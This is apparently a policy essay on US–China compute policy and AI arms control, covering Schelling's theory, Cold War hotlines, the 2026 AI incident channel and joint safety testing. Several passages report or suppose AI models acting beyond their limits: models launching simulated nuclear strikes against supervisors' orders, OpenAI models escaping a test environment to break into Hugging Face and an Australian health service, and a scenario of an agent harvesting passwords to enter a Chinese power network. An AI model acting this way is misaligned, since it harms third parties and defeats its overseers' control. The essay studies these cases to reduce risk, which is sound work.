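# Designing US compute policy to reduce the risk of war and catastrophe

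## What arms control is for, and what it would ask of compute policy

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. American strategists gave it that meaning around 1960, when they were looking for ways the United States and the Soviet Union could avoid nuclear war without first becoming friends. It includes hotlines, exchanges of information and unwritten habits of restraint, as well as treaties that limit weapons.

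Compute policy is much younger than arms control. Compute means the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the calculations those chips perform. The most capable models need very large numbers of specialized chips, and governments have begun to decide who may buy them. In the United States the main purpose so far has been relative advantage, which means keeping or widening a lead over China, chiefly by blocking sales of the best chips to it. A government could instead pursue mutual risk reduction, which means making both sides safer from war and catastrophe, whoever is ahead. The two purposes sometimes recommend the same rule and sometimes opposite ones, and Cold War strategists thought harder about how they conflict than anyone has since.

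### The three aims

The standard statement of arms control's purpose is in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. *Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post on the nuclear-policy blog Arms Control Wonk, reproduces the key passage. Schelling and Halperin wrote that enemies share an interest in "the avoidance of a war that neither side wants", in making their arms race less dangerous and less costly, both politically and economically, and in keeping a war small and restrained if one breaks out.

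In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in *Dædalus* in 2005), Schelling argued that enemies can have interests in common. A gain for Moscow was not always a loss for Washington, because both could lose at once. Suppose each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground. In a crisis, both sides know that whichever fires first will come off better. A government that wants peace may then attack anyway because, as the political scientist Robert Jervis put it in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), it believes the alternative to attacking is being attacked, not peace. Both sides are therefore less safe when both have this ability, and each would do well to give it up if the other did the same. Schelling added that rivals also share an interest in avoiding false alarms, not letting a third country drag them into a war, and saving the money they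 spend on forces that cancel out.

None of this required trust. Schelling thought that pretending to trust would get in the way by muddling the reasoning each side had to follow. He noted that ancient despots who hated each other still exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. Such an arrangement holds because both sides expect that each will abstain only as long as the other does. His example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way, which the two governments were keeping without a signed text or any right of inspection.

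Arms control need not mean fewer arms, a point that surprised readers in 1960 and may still. Missile submarines, for example, are hard to find, so they can survive a surprise attack and their commanders don't need to fire in a hurry. Their missiles were also less accurate than land-based ones, which made them better suited to retaliating than to destroying the enemy's missiles. If both sides built more submarines and relied less on exposed missiles, the number of weapons might rise while the risk of war fell. Schelling called it an open question whether to negotiate for "more arms, less arms, different kinds of arms", and he warned that the result could cost more money. The aims of arms control can therefore conflict, and when they do, preventing war takes priority over saving money.

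Jervis infers that, on this view, arms control is part of security policy rather than a rival to it, so a defense ministry can want it for its own reasons. The same would hold for compute. Mutual risk reduction requires the United States to consider what a given quantity and arrangement of chips leads the other side to fear and do, but it does not require owning fewer chips or training weaker models.

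### Chips, training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run produces the model by adjusting those parameters using data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Training and inference use the same kinds of chip, mostly in data centers, which are buildings that house thousands of these chips along with their power and cooling.

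Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed used × time

The speed is the maker's rated figure, in FLOP per second. The share accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another, which keeps a run below the rated speed.

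One thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent of that rate, together perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Ten times as many chips would finish in about three days. A run a hundred times larger, 10^26 FLOP, would take the original 1,000 chips nearly eight years, or 100,000 chips about 29 days.

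That arithmetic is why compute interests people who think about agreements. Without seeing any code, someone who knows how many chips a rival has, and of what type, can work out the largest run the rival could complete in a month. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider verification (checking that another party is keeping an agreement) difficult for any military capability that rests on software. The few methods they propose include restricting computing hardware, intrusive inspections, and rules about features that an outsider can observe.

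The formula has weaknesses, though. Outsiders have to estimate the share and the time, which the data center's owner knows exactly. Chips that are not training anything may be running many copies of a finished model, which could matter more in a crisis than any training run. And FLOP measure the amount of computation, which is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is, because the same total yields a more capable model as training methods improve. Schelling anticipated this kind of problem with weapons. He wrote that a satellite that looks like a friendly warning device when negotiations open may look like a targeting aid a year later. A threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, would become outdated in the same way unless the parties had agreed how to revise it.

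### What each aim would ask for

Trinkunas and Lin point out in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that non-nuclear technologies might soon be able to paralyze or limit a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which once required nuclear weapons. That would bring back the incentive to strike first and make war more likely. A government that cannot tell what its rival's data centers are producing may suspect the rival of having such a capability, whether or not it does.

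Schelling illustrated the effect of such ignorance with a simple model in which each side feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If both know the true numbers, both can stop at a modest level, but if neither does, each builds against the worst it can imagine. He admitted that real arsenals don't allow such a neat calculation, but the principle applies fairly directly to chips, and it is the main argument for telling a rival something about data centers and large training runs. However, evidence good enough to reassure a rival may reveal more than a government can accept. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, treats this trade-off as a primary reason arms control so often fails, and predicts that it will be worst for technologies like AI, whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

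Preventive attack is a different danger, and the strategists of 1960 paid it less attention. Jervis criticizes them for comparing the payoff of striking first with the payoff of striking second while leaving out how well a state expects to do if peace continues. A state that expects its position to deteriorate badly can have reason to attack even when going first brings only a slight military benefit. A government that believed its rival was a year away from a permanent lead in AI would be in this position. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The threat might deter such bids, but it would also make attacks on data centers an accepted tool of policy, and a government that had misjudged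 how far ahead its rival was could use it.

The goal of gaining an advantage over China conflicts most with the goal of reducing risk for both countries when Washington promises a lead that China can never close. The more convincing that promise is, the more reason Beijing has to act before the United States achieves the lead.

Misread accidents are the most tractable of the routes to war. If an AI agent escaped a test and broke into a foreign network, that country could mistake the intrusion for the start of a cyberattack. For the nuclear version of this problem, Schelling wanted Washington and Moscow to settle in advance who would call whom, what evidence each would need to be reassured, and how to get inspectors to the scene within hours. He even suggested keeping some Russians at strategic points around the United States, so that they could look for themselves and report home through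 channels Moscow believed. The modern counterpart is an incident channel, a standing line that governments use to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Washington and Beijing's 2026 agreement included one.

The second aim, limiting a war once it has begun, bears on AI in two ways. The first is automated escalation. Fujimoto and Benz review a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival nations in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear options on rare occasions. A 2025 study of twelve later models found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are several generations old, and a text-based game is very different from a real command post, so the results are little evidence of how often a current system would do the same. But they do show that a model can escalate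 without anyone asking it to. The US military's plan for linking its command systems relies on AI to sort and analyze incoming information, and its priorities include nuclear command and control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why this differs from buying a faster missile. Earlier weapons changed what armies could do, but AI also affects how they decide what to do. Compute limits offer little help with this, because a model that advises a general runs inference on a modest number of chips, and counting FLOP will not show whether a person reads the advice before acting on it. Keeping people in charge of such decisions requires a separate rule.

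The other place is the data center as a target. A data center is big, fixed and easy to find, so it resembles an exposed missile silo more than a submarine, and the same building may serve an army and a hospital. The precedent of 1940 is mixed on whether two countries at war could agree to leave such buildings alone. Lamberth and Scharre recount how Britain and Germany at first confined their bombing to military targets, each fearing retaliation. Then, in August, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, the Blitz followed, and the restraint ended. Schelling advised making wartime limits unmistakable, since "no nuclear weapons" is far easier to maintain than "only small ones". By that standard, "no attacks on data centers" is a better rule than "no attacks on civilian data centers", but generals would find it harder to accept because it would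 also protect the machines that serve the enemy's forces.

As for the cost of preparing, *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, AI far more able than people, would carry the costs of any other arms race. But an agreement might not save much money. Private companies build most of this capacity for paying customers, so much of the spending would continue without any rivalry between states. In Arms Control Wonk's *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (2018), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon judged that the savings from Cold War arms control were mostly ephemeral, because governments usually spent heavily to win Senate votes for treaties and to exploit or counter the loopholes in them. For compute, reducing haste is a more promising aim than saving money. A company or ministry that believes its rival is close behind has a reason to skip tests, and an agreement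 that eased the pressure could give it more time even if it saved no money.

### Why catastrophe has to join the list

Schelling and Halperin worried about accidents because they could lead to war. A false alarm, for example, might provoke a missile launch. But AI can cause a catastrophe, meaning very large harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, without a war or a decision by any government. The 1961 list would not cover such a catastrophe. AI is a general-purpose technology developed mostly by civilian engineers. Even if the United States and China settled all their disputes, a private firm in either country could still lose control of a system or sell one that helps a small group make a pathogen.

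The reasoning behind the list still applies quite well with this addition. A pathogen or a self-copying program would not stop at a border, so each country has a stake in the other's laboratories being careful. Washington therefore has a reason to want Chinese safety testing to succeed, which it would hardly have if its policy were concerned only with war.

Adding the prevention of catastrophe to the original aims of arms control also creates new conflicts among them. Suppose both countries scattered their AI chips over many small, hidden sites. By Schelling's logic this would be stabilizing, as missile submarines were for nuclear deterrence, since neither country could hope to destroy the other's capacity in one strike. But AI can also endanger the country that owns it, and hidden sites are harder for anyone to inspect and harder for their own government to shut down quickly if a system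 there escapes control.

### Telling the two purposes apart

Officials describe nearly every compute measure as a matter of security. To distinguish measures that reduce risk for both sides from those that seek a relative advantage, it helps to ask whether Washington would still want a measure if it bound both sides equally.

A US ban on selling advanced AI chips to China fails this test, which marks it as a measure for relative advantage. "Equally" in the test has to refer to the ban's effect. Washington would readily accept a Chinese ban on selling advanced chips to the United States, because American companies hardly depend on Chinese AI chips. But a ban that had the same effect on both countries would hold them to the same stock of advanced chips, and Washington would not want that, because the existing policy is meant to give the United States more.

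A hotline passes the test. It binds both sides equally, since a line that only one party answers is useless, and Washington would want one whether it was ahead or behind.

A measure can fail the test without being bad or warlike. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, groups views of arms control by what people believe causes war. Those who blame the military-industrial complex want disarmament. Those who blame particular kinds of weapon want stability, in the tradition of Schelling and Halperin. Those who blame particular kinds of state want advantage, because they believe fewer wars will start if aggressive states are denied dangerous weapons and peaceful states keep their lead. An American official who sees China as the likely aggressor can defend a chip ban on these grounds as a policy for peace. The test shows only that this argument depends on a judgment about China that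 Beijing is unlikely to share.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than it looks, because states also seek advantage through symmetrical limits, as Maurer notes, by restricting whatever the adversary is better at. An equal cap on training runs, agreed while American companies were ahead, might freeze their lead. A useful follow-up question is whether Washington would still sign if it were behind. Mixed motives need not spoil an agreement, however. Maurer's main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defenses and which supporters of disarmament, of stability and of American advantage could all back for their own reasons.

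Schelling observed that a measure narrow enough to analyze properly will often favor one side too much to be acceptable, while the biases in a larger package tend to cancel out. A chip rule that fails the test on its own could therefore still be part of a larger agreement that passes it.

### What the historians dispute

Schelling's idea became known as strategic stability, a condition in which neither side can gain by striking first because the other could always hit back. It has long been credited with guiding American policy and keeping the peace. Historians and political scientists questioned both claims in a 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review. The most thorough critique in the roundtable is historian Francis Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026).

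Gavin starts with Schelling. In July 1961, the year *Strategy and Arms Control* appeared, President Kennedy read a memo by Schelling on the crisis over West Berlin. It advised that nuclear weapons, if used, should raise the level of risk and signal resolve, rather than mainly destroy military targets. The official Paul Nitze later pointed out that if the United States used three nuclear weapons, the Soviets might use six, and at some point somebody would decide to launch a full first strike. Schelling was recommending that the superpowers exploit the same danger of losing control that he elsewhere recommended they reduce.

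American governments were no more consistent. They had promised to defend Western Europe against larger conventional forces, partly so that West Germany would not build its own bomb, and that promise was believable only if the United States kept some nuclear edge. Stability between the superpowers thus worked against stability in Europe. President Nixon, who signed the 1972 agreements, wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the theory behind them. Afterwards the United States spent heavily on missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet ones. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe. American negotiators had themselves listed mobility as a stabilizing feature, but the deployment still set off the last great crisis of the Cold War.

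Gavin's deeper objection is that he finds little historical support for the belief that the technical character of weapons causes wars nobody wants. Jervis, who was far more sympathetic to arms control, had conceded most of this in 1991. He found it hard to name a war in which both sides, as soon as it broke out, would have preferred to return to the peace they had just left. He added that too much stability might even be harmful, because leaders who feel sure that a crisis cannot get out of hand will be more willing to start one. According to Gavin, the superpowers eased their rivalry through a political bargain in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead in nuclear weapons. Under that bargain, West Germany remained non-nuclear and Moscow dropped its demands on West Berlin.

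These are strong points, and they mean that even a well-chosen limit on chips would not keep the peace by itself. The amount of compute in anyone's largest training run, for example, is unlikely to be the reason if the United States and China go to war over Taiwan. But the criticism applies to the theory that technology causes war and to the legend that Washington followed the doctrine faithfully. It does not refute the more modest claim that enemies share some military interests and can act on them. Gavin accepts that the United States and China may now share an interest in controlling how new technologies affect each other and spread to other states.

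According to *The Elusive Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), from the same journal, belief in mutual destruction also shaped how the superpowers competed and communicated, and led them to examine each new technology closely for its effect on the balance. Krepon notes that Washington and Moscow concluded their agreement on avoiding incidents at sea in 1972, the year of the first limits on strategic arms, and set up centers for reducing nuclear risk in 1987, the year of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He infers that limits on weapons made the safety measures possible. The dates fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that both kinds of agreement come when relations improve. If Krepon is right, an incident channel for AI will not last long without some limit on the technology, whereas the simpler explanation would allow the channel to come first.

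## The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents but put no limits on AI itself, so the channel will test Krepon's view. The two governments have taken the channel further than any other measure that would make both sides safer, but each has published only one sentence about it.

### How the two governments got there

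In an early step, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Charlie Andrade, a student writing in China Focus (*The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026), calls the statement brief, non-binding and easy to dismiss. It gave neither side a way to check on the other, and the United States had already adopted the same rule for itself in 2022. The statement was valuable mostly because China endorsed the principle.

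When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The phrase describes relations in general and has little to do with Schelling's concept of strategic stability. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and concluded that they meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting a set of deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

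The incident channel came out of trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and on September 21, two days before Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' economic teams had discussed AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents relevant to national security, and that China's commerce ministry said they had held their first AI dialogue.

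Trump sounded quite different in public. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his talks with Xi he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". On September 25, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the channel.

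### The two texts

The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American passage on AI next to the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items.

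| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

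The two sentences on the channel are nearly identical except in what they call the technology, which suggests that officials negotiated them word by word. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese government kept calling it AI. The two names should cover the same systems, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but neither government has published a definition.

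The Chinese list ends with a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The two countries would then have one line for AI incidents and another for military crises, and an AI agent loose in a military network would fall under both. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, interprets the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

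China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the AI agreement differently. He spoke of using the countries' AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse is something people do with a working model, but an incident channel is needed just as much for models that escape their developers.

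### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare ways of testing models and keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary did not list testing or human judgment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

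As of early December, neither the US nor China had publicly confirmed that the promised November session took place. On November 17 they had still announced no date for it. Two days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes a call from Xi for more coordination on AI risks but no mention of a dialogue session. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session.

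The day after Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". No major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Read literally, the first and broadest version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the third and narrowest would cover only the order that starts an operation, which few governments would leave to software.

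In Xinhua's account, Xi asks that AI always remain under human control but does not mention armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Shenzhen agreement is broader than the Lima statement, but the evidence for it is one American official's description, whereas both governments published the Lima statement.

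There were also reports that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the phrase is better evidence of how Trump felt about the conversation than of any agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes it from Trump's own interview with NBC, in which he added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Even his wording is uncertain. BigGo Finance quotes him that day calling trade relations "very unbalanced", where Ng has "very lopsided", which suggests that BigGo's quotations were translated into another language and back. Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

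### What earlier lines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. The two governments set up the Moscow–Washington hotline the following summer. They used a teleprinter rather than a telephone because a written message is harder to mistranslate and gives the reader time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour to check that the line still worked.

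The US–Soviet hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft toward it. Soviet commanders could have concluded that the United States was entering the war. President Johnson sent a message over the hotline that the planes were only going to investigate, and Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that he had passed it to Egypt's president. Conditions were favorable, because Soviet ships nearby could watch the planes and neither superpower wanted to join the fighting.

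A less famous 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is closer to what an AI channel needs. It required each country to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. Either country could also ask the other about an incident it could not explain.

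The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the US and the Soviet Union addressed harassment between their ships and aircraft, which had sometimes led to collisions. It banned simulated attacks and gave captains signals for announcing what they were about to do. Officers of the two navies also met every year, away from the press, to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common after the agreement.

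In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. The centers exchanged notices in fixed formats, mostly about missile launches and treaty matters, while national leaders handled crisis talks. Under New START, a later treaty, the centers sent each other more than 25,000 notices. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the link to cyber incidents. In 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, with little visible effect.

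Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. The presidents got a direct line in 1998 and the defense ministries in 2008. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's calls for days. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, the US ambassador could not reach a senior Chinese official by phone for hours. In February 2023, an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Beijing has also cut off military talks as punishment, as it did in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

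Some calls have gone through. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese feared an American attack. He called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Li took the call, and could hear Milley out without anyone in Beijing having to take a public position. Most of the failed calls came in the first hours of a public quarrel, when any Chinese official who answered would have had to say something before the leadership had settled its position.

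China Focus' essay on the Lima statement argues that shared vulnerability makes a notification channel self-enforcing, and that the channel needs only one empowered official on each side. The history suggests this is too optimistic. China was also vulnerable in 2001 and 2023, but it had no official with the authority to answer.

### What the new channel has to settle

A working channel needs rules about who sends a message, what triggers it, what it contains, how the receiver knows it is genuine and what the receiver does next. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give. EconoTimes found that by mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

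Staffing may decide whether the channel works. Bessent and He are in charge of economic policy, and a trade official who received a warning at night would have to find the right engineers before anyone could act. A center on the 1987 model would avoid that delay if its staff could send a first notice without a minister's approval. Companies would hold most of the facts, so the speed of the channel would also depend on how quickly a company reported an incident to its own government.

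Defining an incident is harder. Bessent's September proposal covered AI incidents related to national security, and by November he was talking about a serious incident involving a country's own models. But it is unclear which models are a country's own. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, Beijing could reasonably deny that the incident is China's to report. Bessent would probably disagree, since he complained in his interview after Shenzhen that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

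Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In the English version of the Shenzhen readout on the Chinese government's website, Xi wants to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has "security risks" in the same sentence. In English, an AI agent that escapes by accident is a safety problem, while a hacker who uses an agent is a security problem. American officials might therefore expect notice of an accidental escape while Chinese officials were preparing to discuss a hacker.

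One solution is to define incidents by their effects. Each government would notify the other when an AI system developed or run on its territory had entered foreign computers without authorization, or seemed likely to, and the developer could not confirm that the system had stopped. A threshold in FLOP would not work, because the compute used to train an escaped agent is a poor indicator of what it has broken into.

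The message can be short. It should state what happened and when, which networks the system may have reached, whether it is still active, and what the sender has done to stop it. Defenders also need details for finding the system, such as the internet addresses it is using. Admitting what is still unknown helps too, because a confident first report that proves wrong will make the receiver doubt the next one. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

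The 1963 hotline authenticated messages with coding tapes that each government delivered through its embassy. Only someone with a matching tape could produce a message that decoded properly. The modern equivalent is a digital signature, which likewise verifies who sent a message but not whether it is true. Officials would exchange the keys in person and use equipment separate from ordinary government networks, in case an intruder is already inside those networks. A phone call is a poor substitute now that AI can imitate a voice.

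A center that receives a notice should acknowledge it automatically and pass it to the people who defend networks. A promise by both governments not to retaliate for a fixed number of hours would be even more valuable, but neither will want to be restricted while an intruder is active. They might accept a promise to question each other before retaliating, and the 1971 agreement is a precedent for asking. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could settle some of these issues there.

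### An escape, with and without a warning

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them to defend itself, so it used an open model from China. OpenAI has also said that in June, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

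Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, but the next victim could be an electricity company in Guangdong. For example, a US developer could be testing how well an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can break into computers. The agent could find a way onto the internet, search for passwords that would help it finish its task, and get into the Chinese company's network.

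Engineers in Guangdong see a skilled intruder working from rented American servers, moving through dozens of machines at once and demanding no money. They alert Beijing. Analysts there assume that American agencies prepare access to foreign power grids in peacetime, as American officials say China does, and this intrusion looks like an example. If there is a crisis over Taiwan that week, they may fear a blackout followed by warships. They could disconnect the network or accuse Washington publicly. They could also advise striking first, using China's own access to American systems before the Americans find and close it.

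Now suppose the developer detects the incident after six hours and the US government sends China a notice an hour later. Chinese engineers can block the addresses it lists. The notice also gives Beijing an explanation other than an attack, but how believable that explanation is depends on what the notice contains.

Suppose Chinese analysts put the chance of an accident at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, before the message arrives. Washington would send a bare assurance that the incident was an accident after every real accident, and the analysts might think it would also send one as cover after 80 percent of deliberate attacks. The assurance would then multiply the odds of an accident by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, raising their estimate only to about 24 percent.

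Suppose instead that the message lists the machines the agent entered and explains how to shut it out. An honest sender might be able to do this in 90 percent of accidents. The analysts might expect it in only 10 percent of attacks, because it would ruin the attacker's operation. The odds of an accident now rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which brings its probability to about 69 percent. These figures are made up, but whatever the exact numbers, a warning is persuasive to the extent that sending it would damage a liar's plans.

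Even then, Beijing would think there was about a 30% chance that it was under attack, because an attacker might sacrifice one operation to protect a larger one, and because Washington would be relaying the account of a company that had already lost track of the agent once. If Chinese engineers find the intruder before the notice arrives, the notice will look like an excuse. How quickly the developer detects and reports the incident may therefore matter more than any feature of the line between the capitals.

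### Silence, embarrassment and lies

Beijing might not answer a notice sent through the channel. Chinese officials have long complained that crisis lines encourage American ships and planes to operate near China's coast by making it safer. This complaint applies less well to AI, because an AI agent's escape would be an accident, unlike American patrols near China's coast, and Xi himself has asked for coordination on AI risks. His government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A notice also requires less of Beijing than a phone call, since someone only has to read it. Beijing could still suspend the channel after another dispute over Taiwan, as it suspended military talks in 2022.

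Beijing may also fail to send warnings. In 2003 Chinese officials concealed the spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, for months, partly because local officials did not want to report bad news upward. A Chinese company whose AI agent had broken into an American bank would have similar reasons to keep quiet. Washington should expect to send more notices than it receives, at least at first. Sending them would still be worthwhile, because an American notice protects the United States from a Chinese mistake even if China never sends notices itself.

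Another objection is that a warning exposes weakness. A rival would learn that a company could not contain its own model, and might also learn what the model can do and which software flaws it can exploit. The loss is modest for commercial models, since OpenAI disclosed its models' escapes publicly. Neither government is likely to admit that a military or intelligence system has escaped, even though such an escape would be the easiest to mistake for an attack. The channel will probably work best for civilian accidents, and the planned military memorandum would have to cover the others.

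A government could also use the channel to deceive. In 1962 Khrushchev used Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who had become a private contact of the Kennedy family, to assure the president that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive, when nuclear missiles were already on their way. A false AI warning could provide cover for a real attack, or frighten the other side into shutting down a network it needs. To prevent some of this, notices should contain information that the receiver can check, and never software to install, because the sender could easily hide spyware in it.

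The better protection is a record of accurate messages. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and reporting small incidents is a good way to build one. If the two centers have already exchanged fifty notices about minor escapes and the details have checked out, an analyst in Beijing has a reason to believe the notice about the Guangdong power company. Without those earlier notices, the analyst has nothing to compare it with.

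## Joint safety testing

A government that knows how its rival tests AI models can better judge the rival's warnings. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing methods, which The Straits Times reports would cover advanced models before their release. By early December, neither government had reported such an exchange.

Testing here means giving a model tasks that show whether it can or will do something dangerous, such as breaking into a network or helping someone make a pathogen. "Joint testing" can refer to four activities, some of which reveal much more information than others.

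| Activity | What each side shares | What it learns | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Procedures for choosing, running and scoring tests | Which dangers the other side looks for, and how carefully | Techniques that draw more ability out of a model |
| Running the same test separately | Tasks, settings and scores | Whether a score means the same thing in both countries | The tasks, which a developer could train a model to pass |
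| Testing each other's models | Access to a model | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail | The same knowledge, plus answers a rival could train on |
| Testing verification tools together | An instrument and a place to try it | Whether the instrument works | Details of the site, and anything else the instrument picks up |

### What rivals can share safely

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined how cooperation on safety research could backfire. Cooperation might advance AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or let a malicious partner plant a flaw. They judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification research and protocols (written procedures and best practices) than on evaluations or shared infrastructure such as computing clusters.

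Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example would be a common definition of an AI incident, which the new US–China channel still lacks. Sharing can also make sense when only one side has the knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States benefited from Soviet weapons being harder to set off by mistake, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

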